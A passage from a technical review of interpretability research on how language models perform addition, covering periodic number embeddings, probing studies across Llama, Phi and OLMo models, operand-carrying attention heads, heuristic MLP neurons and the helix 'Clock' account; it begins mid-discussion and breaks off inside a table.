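To test whether the model depends on these waves, they filtered some of them out of every block's output. They classed waves with periods above about 10.4 as long and the rest as short.

| Filtered blocks | Accuracy without long periods | Accuracy without short periods |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.12% | 78.36% |
| MLP | 35.89% | 98.10% |
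| Both | 5.94% | 27.08% |

The errors are consistent with this. Without long periods in the MLPs, the model missed by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100 but kept the last digit right. Without short periods in attention, it missed by less than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLP layers mainly approximate the size of the sum and attention layers mainly determine its remainders. The table suggests that the MLPs also contribute substantially to the remainders. Removing short periods from the MLPs alone lowers accuracy by under two points, but removing them when attention has already lost them lowers it from 78 to 27 percent.

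GPT-2-XL trained on the sums from random weights reached 94.44 percent accuracy. It had no short-period spikes, and its wrong answers were off by at most 2. A smaller GPT-2 trained the same way reached only 53.95 percent, but it reached 100 percent in all five runs when it was given GPT-2's pretrained embeddings and these were kept fixed. Pretrained embeddings therefore contain something that later layers can learn to add with. The experiment doesn't show that the periods are responsible, since the same embeddings also encode the size of each number.

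Zhou and colleagues checked other models less thoroughly. GPT-J and Phi-2, given four worked examples in the prompt, had spikes at the same periods in their attention and MLP outputs, but this check did not include the filters. The weights of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2 are closed, so Zhou and colleagues could only look at those models' wrong answers. All of the two GPT models' errors were multiples of 10, as were 87 percent of PaLM-2's. That is weak evidence for Fourier features, because a model that adds column by column and drops a carry is also off by 10, for example when it answers 575 to 347 + 238. None of these addition experiments used a model from the LLaMA, Mistral or Qwen families.

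### Eight models from three families

*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a probe can recover a number's exact value from its embedding in models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 (Microsoft) and OLMo 2 (Allen Institute for AI) families. Each model has only one embedding per number, so a probe can't be trained on one example of 42 and tested on another. The researchers therefore gave every candidate number a fixed list of sines and cosines, and trained the probe to match embeddings to these lists. The probe could then identify numbers left out of its training. It was almost always right, and it did better than probes that assume numbers are encoded along a straight line or as binary digits. When the researchers shuffled the embeddings, the probe's accuracy fell to zero.

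Each model therefore has a wave-like code, though the codes might still differ. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models* (revised in 2026 as *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*), compared the codes directly in eight models from the same three families. They computed the cosine similarity of every pair of number embeddings within each model, then correlated these similarities between models. As a baseline, they did the same with 1,000 random word pieces found in every model's vocabulary. For every pair of models, the correlation was higher for numbers than for the random pieces, although the Phi models matched the others less well. As with other similarity scores, the agreement could still come mostly from the size of the numbers.

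To compare the periods themselves, Štefánik and colleagues then ranked the frequencies in each model by strength and measured the overlap between the top k. At k = 63, all eight models had exactly the same set. They chose 63 because it was the largest cutoff with perfect agreement, so the perfect score partly reflects that choice. Chance still can't explain the result, because a series of 1,000 numbers has about 500 distinct frequencies, and two random selections of 63 would share only about eight. Beyond a cutoff of about 250, however, the random word pieces overlapped more than the numbers did.

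Štefánik and colleagues then looked for the code in the hidden states of six models by training probes on numbers in recipes, dates, diagnostic codes and word problems. Most of the probes recovered over 90 percent of the numbers, and all but three recovered over 70 percent. In three models, a probe trained on every layer but one was 95 to 100 percent accurate on the missing layer, unless that layer was the first or last. In Llama 3.2 1B, the embeddings spread the information over many waves, while the middle layers used a few strong ones. So even within one model, the embeddings and the middle layers encode numbers somewhat differently. Each model also had its own probes, so the experiment doesn't show whether Llama's code for 347 would work in OLMo.

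This comparison excludes Mistral and Qwen because it needs a token for every number up to 999, and their tokenizers have number tokens only for the ten digits. A series of ten values has only five possible periods: 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. Even random differences between the digit embeddings therefore show up at the periods researchers are looking for. Training a probe for the last digit is also a problem, because each digit occurs only once and none is left for testing. For Mistral and Qwen, researchers have to look at hidden states after the model has read several digits.

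Štefánik and colleagues note that their models are centred on English and that results might differ for a Chinese-centred model, because Chinese groups large numbers by ten thousands. This is a further reason for doubt about Qwen, whose training text is partly Chinese.

### Spikes in word vectors and in plain counts

The most informative work on what the periods mean is *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same team that first reported them. It reports spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of transformers such as GPT-2, Llama 3, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3. The same spikes appear in Mamba and xLSTM, which process text recurrently instead of with ordinary attention, and in GloVe and FastText, older collections of word vectors from methods that don't generate text.

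They also found the same spikes without using a model, by counting how often each number occurs in a training corpus and treating the count as a one-dimensional embedding. This makes sense if people write round numbers such as 50 and 300 more often than their neighbours, as in the example of multiples of ten above. Any system that learns how common each number is will also learn these periods. *FoNE*, by many of the same researchers (Zhou, Fu and colleagues), goes further in its abstract, stating that number embeddings primarily reflect frequency in text.

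Text can also produce waves in number embeddings through how often numbers appear together, without any arithmetic. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) proves that when items are arranged in a cycle and their chance of appearing together depends only on the distance between them, the main directions of their word embeddings are sines and cosines. The co-occurrence pattern determines the strength of each wave, so on this account a spike at period 10 would require numbers ten apart to appear together more often than numbers nine or eleven apart.

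### Why a spike doesn't guarantee a readable digit

Fu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of agreement. Spectral convergence means models have spikes at the same periods. Geometric convergence means a linear probe can read a number's remainder from its embedding, such as its last digit, the remainder after division by 10. Their main theorem is that spectral convergence is necessary for geometric convergence but not sufficient.

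The numbers 0 to 999 fall into ten groups by last digit, and each group has an average embedding. Fu and colleagues prove that the total power at period 10 and its fractions (5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2) equals N times the variance of these ten averages. If the power is zero, all ten averages coincide and the probe can't tell the groups apart. Large power means the averages lie far apart, but the groups can still overlap completely if the numbers scatter enough around them, and the power doesn't measure how much they scatter in each direction.

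Their proof uses an embedding with a single coordinate,

v(n) = A · (last digit of n) + B · (n without its last digit).

With A = 5 and B = 0.03, the number 347 gets 5 · 7 + 0.03 · 34 = 36.02. All numbers ending in 7 lie between 35 and 38, and those ending in 8 start at 40, so a probe can separate all ten groups. With B = 50, 347 gets 1,735, 348 gets 1,740 and 357 gets 1,785. The numbers are now in their ordinary order, so the last digit repeatedly runs from 0 to 9. A linear classifier can only cut this line into ten stretches and assign one digit to each, so it gets at most 10.9 percent right, against 10 percent for guessing. The power at period 10 and its fractions is the same in both cases, because B doesn't affect the differences between the group averages.

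The "necessary" half of the theorem holds for logistic regression, the probe that Fu and colleagues use, because logistic regression learns nothing from groups with equal averages. It can fail for other classifiers. Suppose three even numbers have the values −1, −1 and 2, and three odd numbers have the values 1, 1 and −2. Both groups average zero, so there is no power at period 2, but a cut at zero still classifies four of the six correctly.

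They then showed that the problem occurs in practice. They trained several models with up to about 320 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text, using the Llama 3 tokenizer, and scored the probes with Cohen's κ:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T),

where T is the number of possible remainders. A κ of 0 is guessing and 100 percent is perfect. For the last digit, a transformer scored 85 and a Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent design that a later Qwen version uses in some of its layers, scored 78. For even against odd they scored 96 and 95. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, stayed at chance on every remainder although its power at period 10 was larger than the transformer's. Its variation within each group was so strong in some directions that it drowned out the periodic signal.

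### What makes the remainders readable

Fu and colleagues trained the same transformer on text damaged in different ways to find out where readable digits come from. All versions kept the spikes, but the scores for the last digit varied widely.

| What the transformer could learn from | κ for the last digit (%) |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers within view of one another | 77.2 |
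| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers within view of one another | 53.0 |
| One number at a time, with surrounding words | 45.0 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Sequences of numbers swapped in from other documents | 28.8 |
| Every number drawn at random by its overall frequency | about 0 |

The last row shows that frequency alone produces spikes but nothing the probe can use. The words around a number help, and other nearby numbers and a longer context help further. These results qualify the statement in the *FoNE* abstract, because a transformer trained on ordinary text evidently learns much more about numbers than how common they are.

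The architecture and the optimizer (the rule that updates the weights in training) also affect the score. Using AdamW instead of Muon lowered the transformer's score from 85.4 to 72.1 and Gated DeltaNet's from 77.8 to 69.7, but raised Mamba-2's from 76.7 to 80.1. Reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 changed nothing, but adding residual connections, which give it a residual stream like a transformer's, raised its score to 39. LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen all have residual connections, so the LSTM's failure is no reason to expect them to fail, though it does show that spikes are a poor test.

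Large pretrained models pass the better test easily. The table gives κ in percent for single-token numbers.

| Model | Even/odd | Remainder by 3 | By 5 | By 7 | By 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 99.4 | −3.5 | 98.5 | −9.4 | 99.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100.0 | 34.3 | 99.7 | −7.1 | 99.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100.0 | 73.7 | 99.9 | −10.1 | 99.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | −10.2 | 100.0 |
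| Mamba 2.8B | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 5.7 | 99.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 84.4 | 99.9 |

The models' agreement on 2, 5 and 10 is real and goes beyond spikes, but it doesn't extend to every property of numbers. The three Llama models range from 34 to almost 100 on remainders by 3, a larger difference than any between Llama 3 8B and Mamba on remainders by 2, 5 and 10.

Fu and colleagues also tested numbers up to 999,999, which take two or three tokens. They probed the middle layer at the number's last token in GPT-2, Llama 3, Mamba and Falcon-Mamba models. In all of them, the probe recovered the last digit with a κ of at least 98 and the last three digits with a κ of 88 to 99, but it did no better than chance on remainders by 7. The last token doesn't determine the whole number, which is why they consider this a harder test, but for most six-digit numbers in Llama 3 it does determine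 the remainders that the probe recovered. In 324478, for example, the last token is 478, which fixes the last three digits. The experiment didn't include Mistral or Qwen models. The test would be harder for them, because the last token would be only the 8 and the model would have to bring in the 7 and the 4 from earlier positions.

### Periods from the notation

Training on addition alone can also produce the pattern. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on addition problems. With operands of up to nine digits, split into three-digit tokens, the models developed sharp spikes, and probes for 2, 5 and 10 were near-perfect under both optimizers. With operands and sums below 1,000, each a single token, the result depended on the optimizer and the random seed, and the probes stayed near chance. One AdamW run eventually learned to add unseen pairs, and another never did.

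They attribute the difference to what the model has to output. In 123647 + 200831 = 324478, the last tokens of the operands add up to 1478, but the model has to write 478 and carry the 1. It therefore has to add modulo 1,000, which favours periods that divide 1,000. These small models used the same matrix for the embedding and output layers, so this requirement shaped the embeddings directly. A sum like 347 + 231 stays below 1,000, so it doesn't favour these periods. Most experiments on Llama 3 use such sums, so its periods probably come from text and longer calculations. By the same logic, a model with one token per digit, such as Mistral or Qwen, has to add modulo 10 at every position, which favours a period of 10.

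The periods that appear depend on the number base. When the team trained models on six-digit addition in different bases, base 10 again gave readable remainders for division by 2, 5 and 10, base 15 gave them for 3, 5 and 15, and base 16 gave none. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that 10 and 15 are each the product of two different primes, so the task splits into two smaller, independent tasks, while 16 is a power of 2 and doesn't allow this split.

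### From shared periods to a shared circuit

If Llama, Mistral and Qwen have the same periods, the simplest explanation is that all three learned from text in which people write numbers in base 10 and favour round ones. The models could have the same periods even if they add numbers in different ways.

OLMo 2 32B seems to add well even without the pattern. Kadlčík and colleagues found that its embeddings are irregular and that their probe performs poorly on them. Yet the model got only 0.05 percent of additions wrong, compared with 0.24 percent for Llama 3 8B. Its later layers may well build a periodic code that the embeddings lack, but the team examined only the embeddings. Štefánik and colleagues left out models above 30 billion parameters, so their work doesn't settle the matter.

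Some evidence suggests that Llama uses the pattern. Kadlčík and colleagues took the four numbers that their probe misread in the smallest Llama 3 model (0, 4, 977 and 999) and adjusted their embeddings to fit the waves. Errors on additions involving these numbers fell from 17.6 to 13.0 percent, so the embeddings affect the answers, but most of the errors remained. In Llama 3 8B, only 8 percent of wrong additions involved a number that the probe misread.

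A model that depends on periodic embeddings could still combine them in different ways, as the Clock and Pizza networks do. In a language model, MLP neurons could also respond to ranges and last digits without rotating anything. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to trace the two operands to the "=" and find out what the model does with them there. Some report a helix that the model uses to add, and others report separate circles for the digits, which researchers can also look for in Mistral and Qwen.

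## Attention heads that carry the operands and MLP neurons that produce the sum

Studies that trace the operands through a model repeatedly find that a few attention heads copy the two numbers to the last token, usually "=", where later MLP layers turn them into the answer. This is the most replicated finding about addition in language models, but nearly all the replications come from LLaMA models and two older open models, Pythia and GPT-J. Only one of the main studies includes Mistral, and none includes Qwen.

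### The same route in LLaMA 2 and Mistral

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan described this route in 2023 in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models using Causal Mediation Analysis*. They intervened on hidden states and found that early MLP layers process the numbers and the operator, attention moves the information to the last position, and later MLP layers add information about the result at that position. They identified the layers involved but not the individual heads or neurons.

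Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, looked for the heads in LLaMA 2 7B and 13B. They generated 10,000 addition prompts, such as "42 plus 34 is equal to", and paired each with a prompt that doesn't ask for a sum, such as "42 nothing 34 is equal to". They used path patching, a variant of activation patching. They replaced one head's output with its output from the other prompt and held all other heads at their original values, so the change could reach the prediction only through the residual stream and the MLP layers.

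Fewer than 5 percent of the heads mattered, and in LLaMA 2 7B these were mostly in layers 12 to 17, counting from 0. Patching head 22 of layer 12 alone lowered the logit of the correct answer by 14 percent. Some of the important heads attended mainly to the operands and others to the operator. When Zhang and colleagues disabled the important heads one after another, accuracy fell by around 70 percent, whereas disabling randomly chosen heads changed it by less than 2 percent.

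The choice of paired prompts affects which heads this method can find. Both prompts contain the same numbers, so a head that always copied 42 to the last token would have the same output in both, and patching it would have no effect. The method therefore finds heads whose output changes when the prompt asks for a sum. Later studies of Llama 3 change the operands instead, so their lists of heads aren't directly comparable with this one.

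To trace the calculation, Zhang and colleagues compared the vectors entering and leaving each MLP layer with the output vectors of the number tokens. For "4 + 3 =", the numbers 3 and 4 ranked highest in layers 17 and 19, then 6 and 1 in layers 20 and 21, and finally 7 in layers 22, 23, 25 and 27. The neighbouring numbers 6 and 8 also ranked near the top in layer 23, but ranked lower in later layers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model first finds the approximate answer and then refines it. Zhou and colleagues saw the same kind of progression in GPT-2-XL.

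An appendix extends the comparison to Mistral-7B, where the important heads are also few and in the middle layers. In both LLaMA 2 7B and Mistral-7B, the similarity between the MLP inputs and the operands starts to rise at layer 13. The turning point is layer 18 in LLaMA 2 and layer 20 in Mistral, and the change ends at layer 28 in both. The two models are well matched for this comparison because both have 32 layers and use one token per digit.

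This is good evidence that the two families divide the work between attention and MLP layers in the same way, but we can infer little from it about the algorithm. The curves show the depths at which the operands arrive and the answer forms, and two models that calculate the answer differently could have identical curves.

### One head in the first LLaMA

Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, removed each of the 1,024 attention heads in the original LLaMA 7B, one at a time, by setting its parameters to zero, and tested the model on 1,600 two-digit problems each time. Removing any one of 976 heads lowered accuracy by at most 2 points. Removing head 22 of layer 17 lowered accuracy on addition from 96.8 to 42.9 percent, but on division only from 51.4 to 48.2. Removing head 19 of layer 14 mainly affected division,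 which fell to 13.8 percent, while addition fell only to 92.5.

Yu and Ananiadou propose that the head in layer 17 stores parameters for memorized one-digit sums, which longer sums also need. They infer this because removing the head does similar damage to additions of one, two and three digits, and to steps with a carry (57.1 percent) and without one (59.2 percent). But removing a head that only brought the operands to the last token would have the same effect, because no sum can succeed without its operands.

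They then compared neurons in the intact model and in the model without this head. On "3+5=", the neurons whose contribution fell most had output vectors close to the token "8" and to words for eight in several languages. The activation of one neuron in layer 28 fell from 6.21 to 0.95. Similar neurons in layers 19 and 25 also raised this neuron's activation, so the neurons for a given answer reinforce one another from layer to layer.

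In a test on all one-digit additions and subtractions, Yu and Ananiadou selected the 99 most important neurons for each problem. Removing them left no correct answers, while removing all the other neurons in layers 17 to 31 lowered accuracy by only 3.9 percent, which shows that few neurons produce the answer to each problem. The test doesn't explain what determines which of these neurons activate, because Yu and Ananiadou selected them separately for each problem and favoured those that make its answer more likely.

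Yu and Ananiadou report the same results and mechanisms in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021. GPT-J has a different developer and an older design than LLaMA, so the pattern extends beyond LLaMA, but this does not show that it holds in Mistral or Qwen.

### Two layers of transfer in Llama 3

Llama 3 is easier to study because it has one token for each number up to 999. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used prompts of four tokens, such as "226-68=", with operands from 0 to 300. They patched one component at a time with activations from another randomly chosen problem and kept the components with the largest effect. For addition in Llama 3 8B, six heads and the MLP layers reached a faithfulness of 0.97. Multiplication needed 20 heads to reach 0.90.

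Three heads serve all four operations. From the last position, head 21 of layer 16 attends to the first operand, head 13 of layer 15 to the second operand and head 2 of layer 2 to the operator. When Nikankin and colleagues cut off all earlier attention into the positions these heads read from, performance stayed the same, so each head carries information about a single token and not a partial result.

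The faithfulness score of 0.97 is based on the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token. It measures how close the correct answer's logit is to the highest one, so a score of 0.97 does not mean that the circuit gets 97 percent of sums right. If the correct answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong answer has the highest logit, 20, the ratio is 0.95 even though the model answers incorrectly.

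Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, applied a stricter test by counting how many originally correct answers remain correct. They also removed much more of the model, in three steps:

1. In the early layers, no token receives information about the other tokens in its particular prompt. The experimenters replace its vector with the average over many prompts of the same form that have the same token at that position. This preserves general information, for example that the prompt is an addition, but removes the other operand.
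2. In the next few layers, only the last token can attend to the others.
3. In all remaining layers, each token can attend only to itself and to a start-of-text marker, so the rest of the calculation has to happen at the last token.

They searched for the longest first stage and the shortest second stage that still left the model able to add. The table gives their results for sums of two numbers.

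| Model | Layers with no exchange | Layers of transfer | Originally correct sums still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0–14 | 15–16 | 85.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0–14 | 15–16 | 77.1% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0–8 | 9–15 | 62.0% |
| GPT-J | 0–8 | 9–16 | 64.7% |

In Llama 3, two layers of transfer are enough for most sums. The original model answered 99.4 percent of three-number sums correctly, and 99.5 percent of those correct answers stayed correct when transfer was limited to two layers. Five of the 64 heads in these layers were enough to keep accuracy at 95.5 percent. Two of the five are the operand heads that Nikankin and colleagues had found by a different method, and another attends to the third operand.

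About one in seven two-number sums in Llama 3 fails under these restrictions. A likely reason is that four of the six addition heads that Nikankin and colleagues found lie before layer 15, where the restrictions block exchange between tokens. In Pythia and GPT-J more than a third of the sums fail, so the three stages describe those models less well. Mamidanna and colleagues left out Qwen because its tokenizer splits numbers into digits, which their averaging method can't handle without being extended.

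Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, located the end of the transfer in Llama 3 8B without restricting the early layers. Yan copied the residual stream at the last token from one addition prompt to another. Copying it after any of the first 16 layers never produced the source prompt's answer, while copying it from layer 17 onwards always did. Copying the stream at all other positions instead produced the source prompt's answer about 99 percent of the time up to layer 16 and almost never afterwards.

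Yan then switched off attention in every layer from a chosen layer onward. Starting at layer 17 reduced accuracy to about zero, but starting at layer 18 left at least 99.9 percent of the answers correct. Yan counts layers from 1, so this layer 17 is layer 16 in Mamidanna and colleagues' numbering. The transfer therefore ends at the same layer in both studies.

Once the operands have reached the last token, its vector also contains directions for the digits of the result. Yan could change an answer from 423 to 453, for example, by subtracting the direction for a tens digit of 2 and adding the one for 5. But the directions depend on the other digits. A tens-digit direction from sums in the four hundreds mostly failed on sums in other hundreds, unless Yan first applied a rotation fitted to the new range. A direction copied from Llama 3 into Qwen could fail for the same reason, even if the two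 models add the same way.

### How heuristic neurons add 42 and 212

Nikankin and colleagues give the most detailed account of the MLP layers. They propose that Llama 3 adds with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the operands or the result. The sum 42 + 212 = 254 fits several of the patterns they published as examples.

The process starts at the operands' positions, where some neurons in the first MLP layer respond to features of a single number. One is active for numbers above 100, another for numbers that end in 8, and a third for numbers near 17 or 170. The operand heads later copy the enriched vectors of 42 and 212 to the "=" position, where the neurons in layers 16 to 31 respond to their combination.

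| Neuron in Llama 3 8B | Patterns it matches | Does 42 + 212 fit? | Number tokens it raises most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10226 in layer 16 | first operand up to 50 or 100; second operand up to 100 | yes, through the 42 | no clear pattern |
| 1463 in layer 17 | an operand that leaves remainder 2 after division by 5 | yes, both operands | almost all end in 2 |
| 2919 in layer 31 | result with tens digit 6, or ending in 64 | no | 164, 163, 464, 363 |
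| 9208 in layer 31 | result from 240 to 300, or with tens digit 5 | yes | 254, then the other numbers from 250 to 259 |

Each neuron has a fixed output vector, which the model multiplies by the neuron's activation and adds to the residual stream. Ignoring the final normalization, a neuron with activation h and output vector v changes the logit of 254 by

h · (v · u),

where u is the column of the output matrix that belongs to the token 254. The model adds up these changes over all active neurons.

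Neuron 9208 raises the answer directly. Neurons 10226 and 1463 each respond to a single operand, so they can't determine the sum on their own, and the numbers they raise most aren't the answer. Nikankin and colleagues call these indirect heuristics and suggest that later layers use them as inputs.

Neurons that are each imprecise can together produce an exact answer. Suppose one neuron adds 1 to the logits of numbers from 240 to 270, a second adds 1 to those of numbers with tens digit 5, and a third adds 1 to those of numbers ending in 4. The logit of the answer, 254, then rises by 3, while those of 253, 244 and 154 rise by 2 each. After the softmax, a lead of 1 makes 254 about 2.7 times as likely as each of the others. With ten neurons of each kind, the lead is 10 and 254 is about 22,000 times as likely.

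Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the model neither follows a robust algorithm nor recalls memorized sums. Whether it follows an algorithm depends on what counts as one. McCracken and colleagues describe networks that learned modular addition as also narrowing down the answer with overlapping groups of numbers, and they regard this as one general algorithm. The periodic number embeddings fit this account, because a neuron whose input is a wave of period 5 would respond to remainders after division by 5. Nikankin and colleagues treat Fourier features as part of a more complex mechanism.

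### How much the heuristics explain

Nikankin and colleagues ranked the neurons in each of the 16 later layers by their patching effect and found that the top 200 per layer, about 1.4 percent, were enough for high faithfulness. They then tried to assign these 3,200 neurons to patterns. For a pattern that covers k of the test sums, they took the k sums on which a neuron contributed most and gave the neuron that pattern's label if at least 60 percent of those sums fit the pattern. 91 percent of the neurons received at least one label.

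The long list of possible patterns included 249 remainders (83 each for the two operands and the result), as well as ranges and digit patterns. A neuron with random activity would still rarely pass, since a pattern that covers one sum in ten would match only about a tenth of its strongest responses. A neuron whose activity changes smoothly with the size of the result could pass much more easily, because its strongest responses would fall in a continuous range. The labels are therefore useful descriptions, but they don't prove that the model uses these particular categories.

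Two removal experiments test whether a neuron's label predicts which problems depend on it. In the first, Nikankin and colleagues disabled all neurons with a given label, across the four operations, and tested problems that had been answered correctly. Accuracy fell from about 95 percent by an average of 29 points on problems that fit the label, and by less on problems that didn't. Most answers stayed correct, as one would expect if many patterns support each answer. In the second, they used the operands and the correct result to predict which neurons a problem should depend on. Removing those neurons lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose labels didn't fit the problem.

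The account explains errors less well. Problems that Llama 3 got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right. The matching neurons gave the correct answer less total support on the problems it got wrong, which Nikankin and colleagues consider the main cause of the errors, but the difference was small.

Repeating the main experiments in Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J gave similar results, although removing neurons had a weaker effect in the last two. The circuit search used only additions that the model answered correctly. Llama 3 8B answers 97 percent of the test additions correctly, but Pythia answers only 30 percent and GPT-J 23 percent. The results for the two models outside the Llama family therefore cover a minority of sums, possibly the easier ones.

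The replications show that each model has a small set of neurons with such patterns and depends on them, but they don't compare how many neurons of each type the models have. One model could rely mostly on neurons with range patterns and another mostly on neurons with last-digit patterns, and both would fit these results.

Anthropic's 2025 study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku provides some support from a different method. It traced how learned features influence one another, rather than patching neurons, and found one path for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. This is compatible with the heuristics account, since range neurons could make up the path for size, and neurons for remainders and digit patterns could make up the path for the last digit. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, nevertheless list it as an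 alternative to that account. Outsiders can't run the same neuron tests on Claude because its weights are closed.

### Symbols, word problems and code

Most of these experiments use bare expressions such as "42+212=", but sums often appear in text or code. Mamidanna and colleagues tested their restricted version of Llama 3 8B on other wordings. It kept all of the correct answers to "The sum of A and B is" but only 0.5 percent of those to a story about John's and Jane's cookies and 0.1 percent of those to a short Python program. The unrestricted model solved over 99 percent of both the story and the program problems. These evidently require information to move between tokens in ways that the restricted model blocks, perhaps to work out which numbers to add.

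In July 2026, Naganna and colleagues tested whether the final calculation also differs. They gave three models (Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.2 1B) the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. They ranked the neurons separately for each format, first with a fast gradient-based approximation and then by exact patching of the top 2,000 in each layer. The overlap between the three formats was largest among the most important neurons, the top 50 to 100 per layer, and declined when they included more.

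Naganna and colleagues also looked for calculations that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 percent of the errors in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the failures come from different activations of a shared circuit, not from separate circuits.

The correction rate is weaker evidence for this than the overlap. The copied neurons are at the last token in the later layers, where they already make the correct answer more likely, so copying them would probably repair the output even if the failed run had used other neurons. The overlap doesn't have this problem because the neurons were ranked separately for each format.

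Together, the two studies suggest that in Llama 3 the wording of the prompt affects how the operands reach the last token much more than it affects which neurons add them. A comparison with Mistral or Qwen is therefore more likely to find a stable mechanism in the later MLP layers than in the attention heads.

### What the architecture forces and what it leaves open

Part of this agreement comes from the architecture, since attention has to bring the operands, or something computed from them, to the position that predicts the answer. Finding heads that attend to the operands, followed by layers that contain the answer, is therefore not evidence that two models learned the same circuit. Similarly, the success rate in Yan's copying experiment had to be zero before the first layer and 100% after the last, so we learn about Llama 3 only from where the rate changes and how abruptly.

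The architecture allows a model to add numbers before the last token. In "347+231=", the position of 231 can attend to 347, so a model could compute 578 there and copy it to "=". Llama 3 8B doesn't rely on this, since Nikankin and colleagues could cut off the operand positions without loss. When adding three numbers, it could add the first two before it reaches the third, but it doesn't rely on such partial sums either. The Llama 3 models thus add everything at the last token even though they could start earlier, and Pythia and GPT-J do so to a lesser degree. In Mistral-7B, the curves from Zhang and colleagues are consistent with addition at the last token but don't rule out earlier partial results.

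Attention heads, like MLP layers, can do some of the arithmetic, as they do in the Clock algorithm, because their attention weights depend on the operands and multiply the values they copy.

The number of heads could also differ between models. A model with 1,024 heads could spread the transfer over hundreds of them, and Llama 3 8B uses more than three times as many for multiplication as for addition. All the models tested so far use few heads for addition, but the studies counted them in different ways. The count for Llama 3 8B is a set of six heads that is sufficient for addition, whereas the count for LLaMA 7B comes from removing one head at a time. Comparing the two models would require counting the heads the same way in both.

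Depth is easier to compare. The table lists the turning points that Zhang and colleagues report and the first layer at which Nikankin and colleagues can decode the answer with a probe. Both indicate where the answer starts to form.

| Model | Measure | Layer | Share of total depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | turning point | 18 of 32 | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | turning point | 18 of 40 | 45% |
| Mistral-7B | turning point | 20 of 32 | 63% |
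| Llama 3 8B | probe | 16 of 32 | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B | probe | 39 of 80 | 49% |
| Pythia-6.9B | probe | 14 of 32 | 44% |
| GPT-J | probe | 17 of 28 | 61% |

All seven models reach this point roughly halfway through their layers. By the first measure, Mistral-7B is closer to LLaMA 2 7B than the two LLaMA 2 models are to each other, so depth is no reason to think that Mistral adds differently. Depth also can't establish that Mistral adds the same way, because Pythia and GPT-J fall in the same range, and models could reach this point at similar depths even if they added by different methods.

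Comparing the neuron patterns would be the most informative, but that comparison is missing for Mistral and Qwen. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models with one token per digit might lead to different conclusions. Such models have no token for 254, so they can't have an exact counterpart to neuron 9208, which promotes the tokens for 254 and nearby numbers. At "=", they could have a neuron that responds to the same range of results but promotes the token "2". A researcher would therefore have to compare which sums activate the neurons, separately for each digit of the answer, rather than which tokens the neurons promote.

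## The Clock algorithm in GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3.1, and in newer models

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) proposed an explanation of what neurons compute together, which a catalogue of single neurons' responses doesn't provide. They proposed that language models place each number on several circles and add by combining angles, much like the Clock algorithm of small networks. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, so their evidence covers LLaMA but not Mistral or Qwen.

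Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the models on 10,000 sums with operands from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 percent right, Pythia 77.2 percent and Llama 3.1 98.0 percent. Nikankin and colleagues had measured far lower accuracy for GPT-J and Pythia. The difference probably comes from the smaller operands and an added instruction, such as "Output ONLY a number", which Kantamneni and Tegmark found helped considerably.

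### A line and four circles

In GPT-J's residual stream after the first layer, periods of 2, 5 and 10 stood out, as they do in number embeddings. The main direction of variation also rose almost in a straight line from 0 to 99. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore modelled the vector for a number a as

h(a) = C · B(a), where

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)].

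B(a) is a list of nine values, which the matrix C turns into a vector as wide as the residual stream. The resulting shape combines four circles with one line. With a single circle, the numbers would wind around the line like a spiral staircase, which is why the researchers call the shape a helix.

Kantamneni and Tegmark based their choice of periods only partly on the data. They chose a period of 100 partly because long waves were strong and partly because people write numbers in base 10. The spike at period 2 appeared when they analyzed 360 numbers but not 361. They kept period 2 because later tests showed that the model uses it.

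To find C, they reduced the vectors at the first operand to 100 dimensions and fitted the nine functions by linear regression. They then tested whether the model could add with the fitted vector in place of the real one. For example, the experimenter gives GPT-J the prompt "52+31=" and replaces the vector at 52 with h(47). If the helix contains the information needed for addition, the logit of 78 should rise. The table gives the average rise in GPT-J over 100 pairs of prompts, at the layer where each replacement worked best.

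| Replacement for the operand's vector | Rise in the correct logit | Share of the full effect |
|---|---|---|
| the real vector for that number | 8.34 | 100% |
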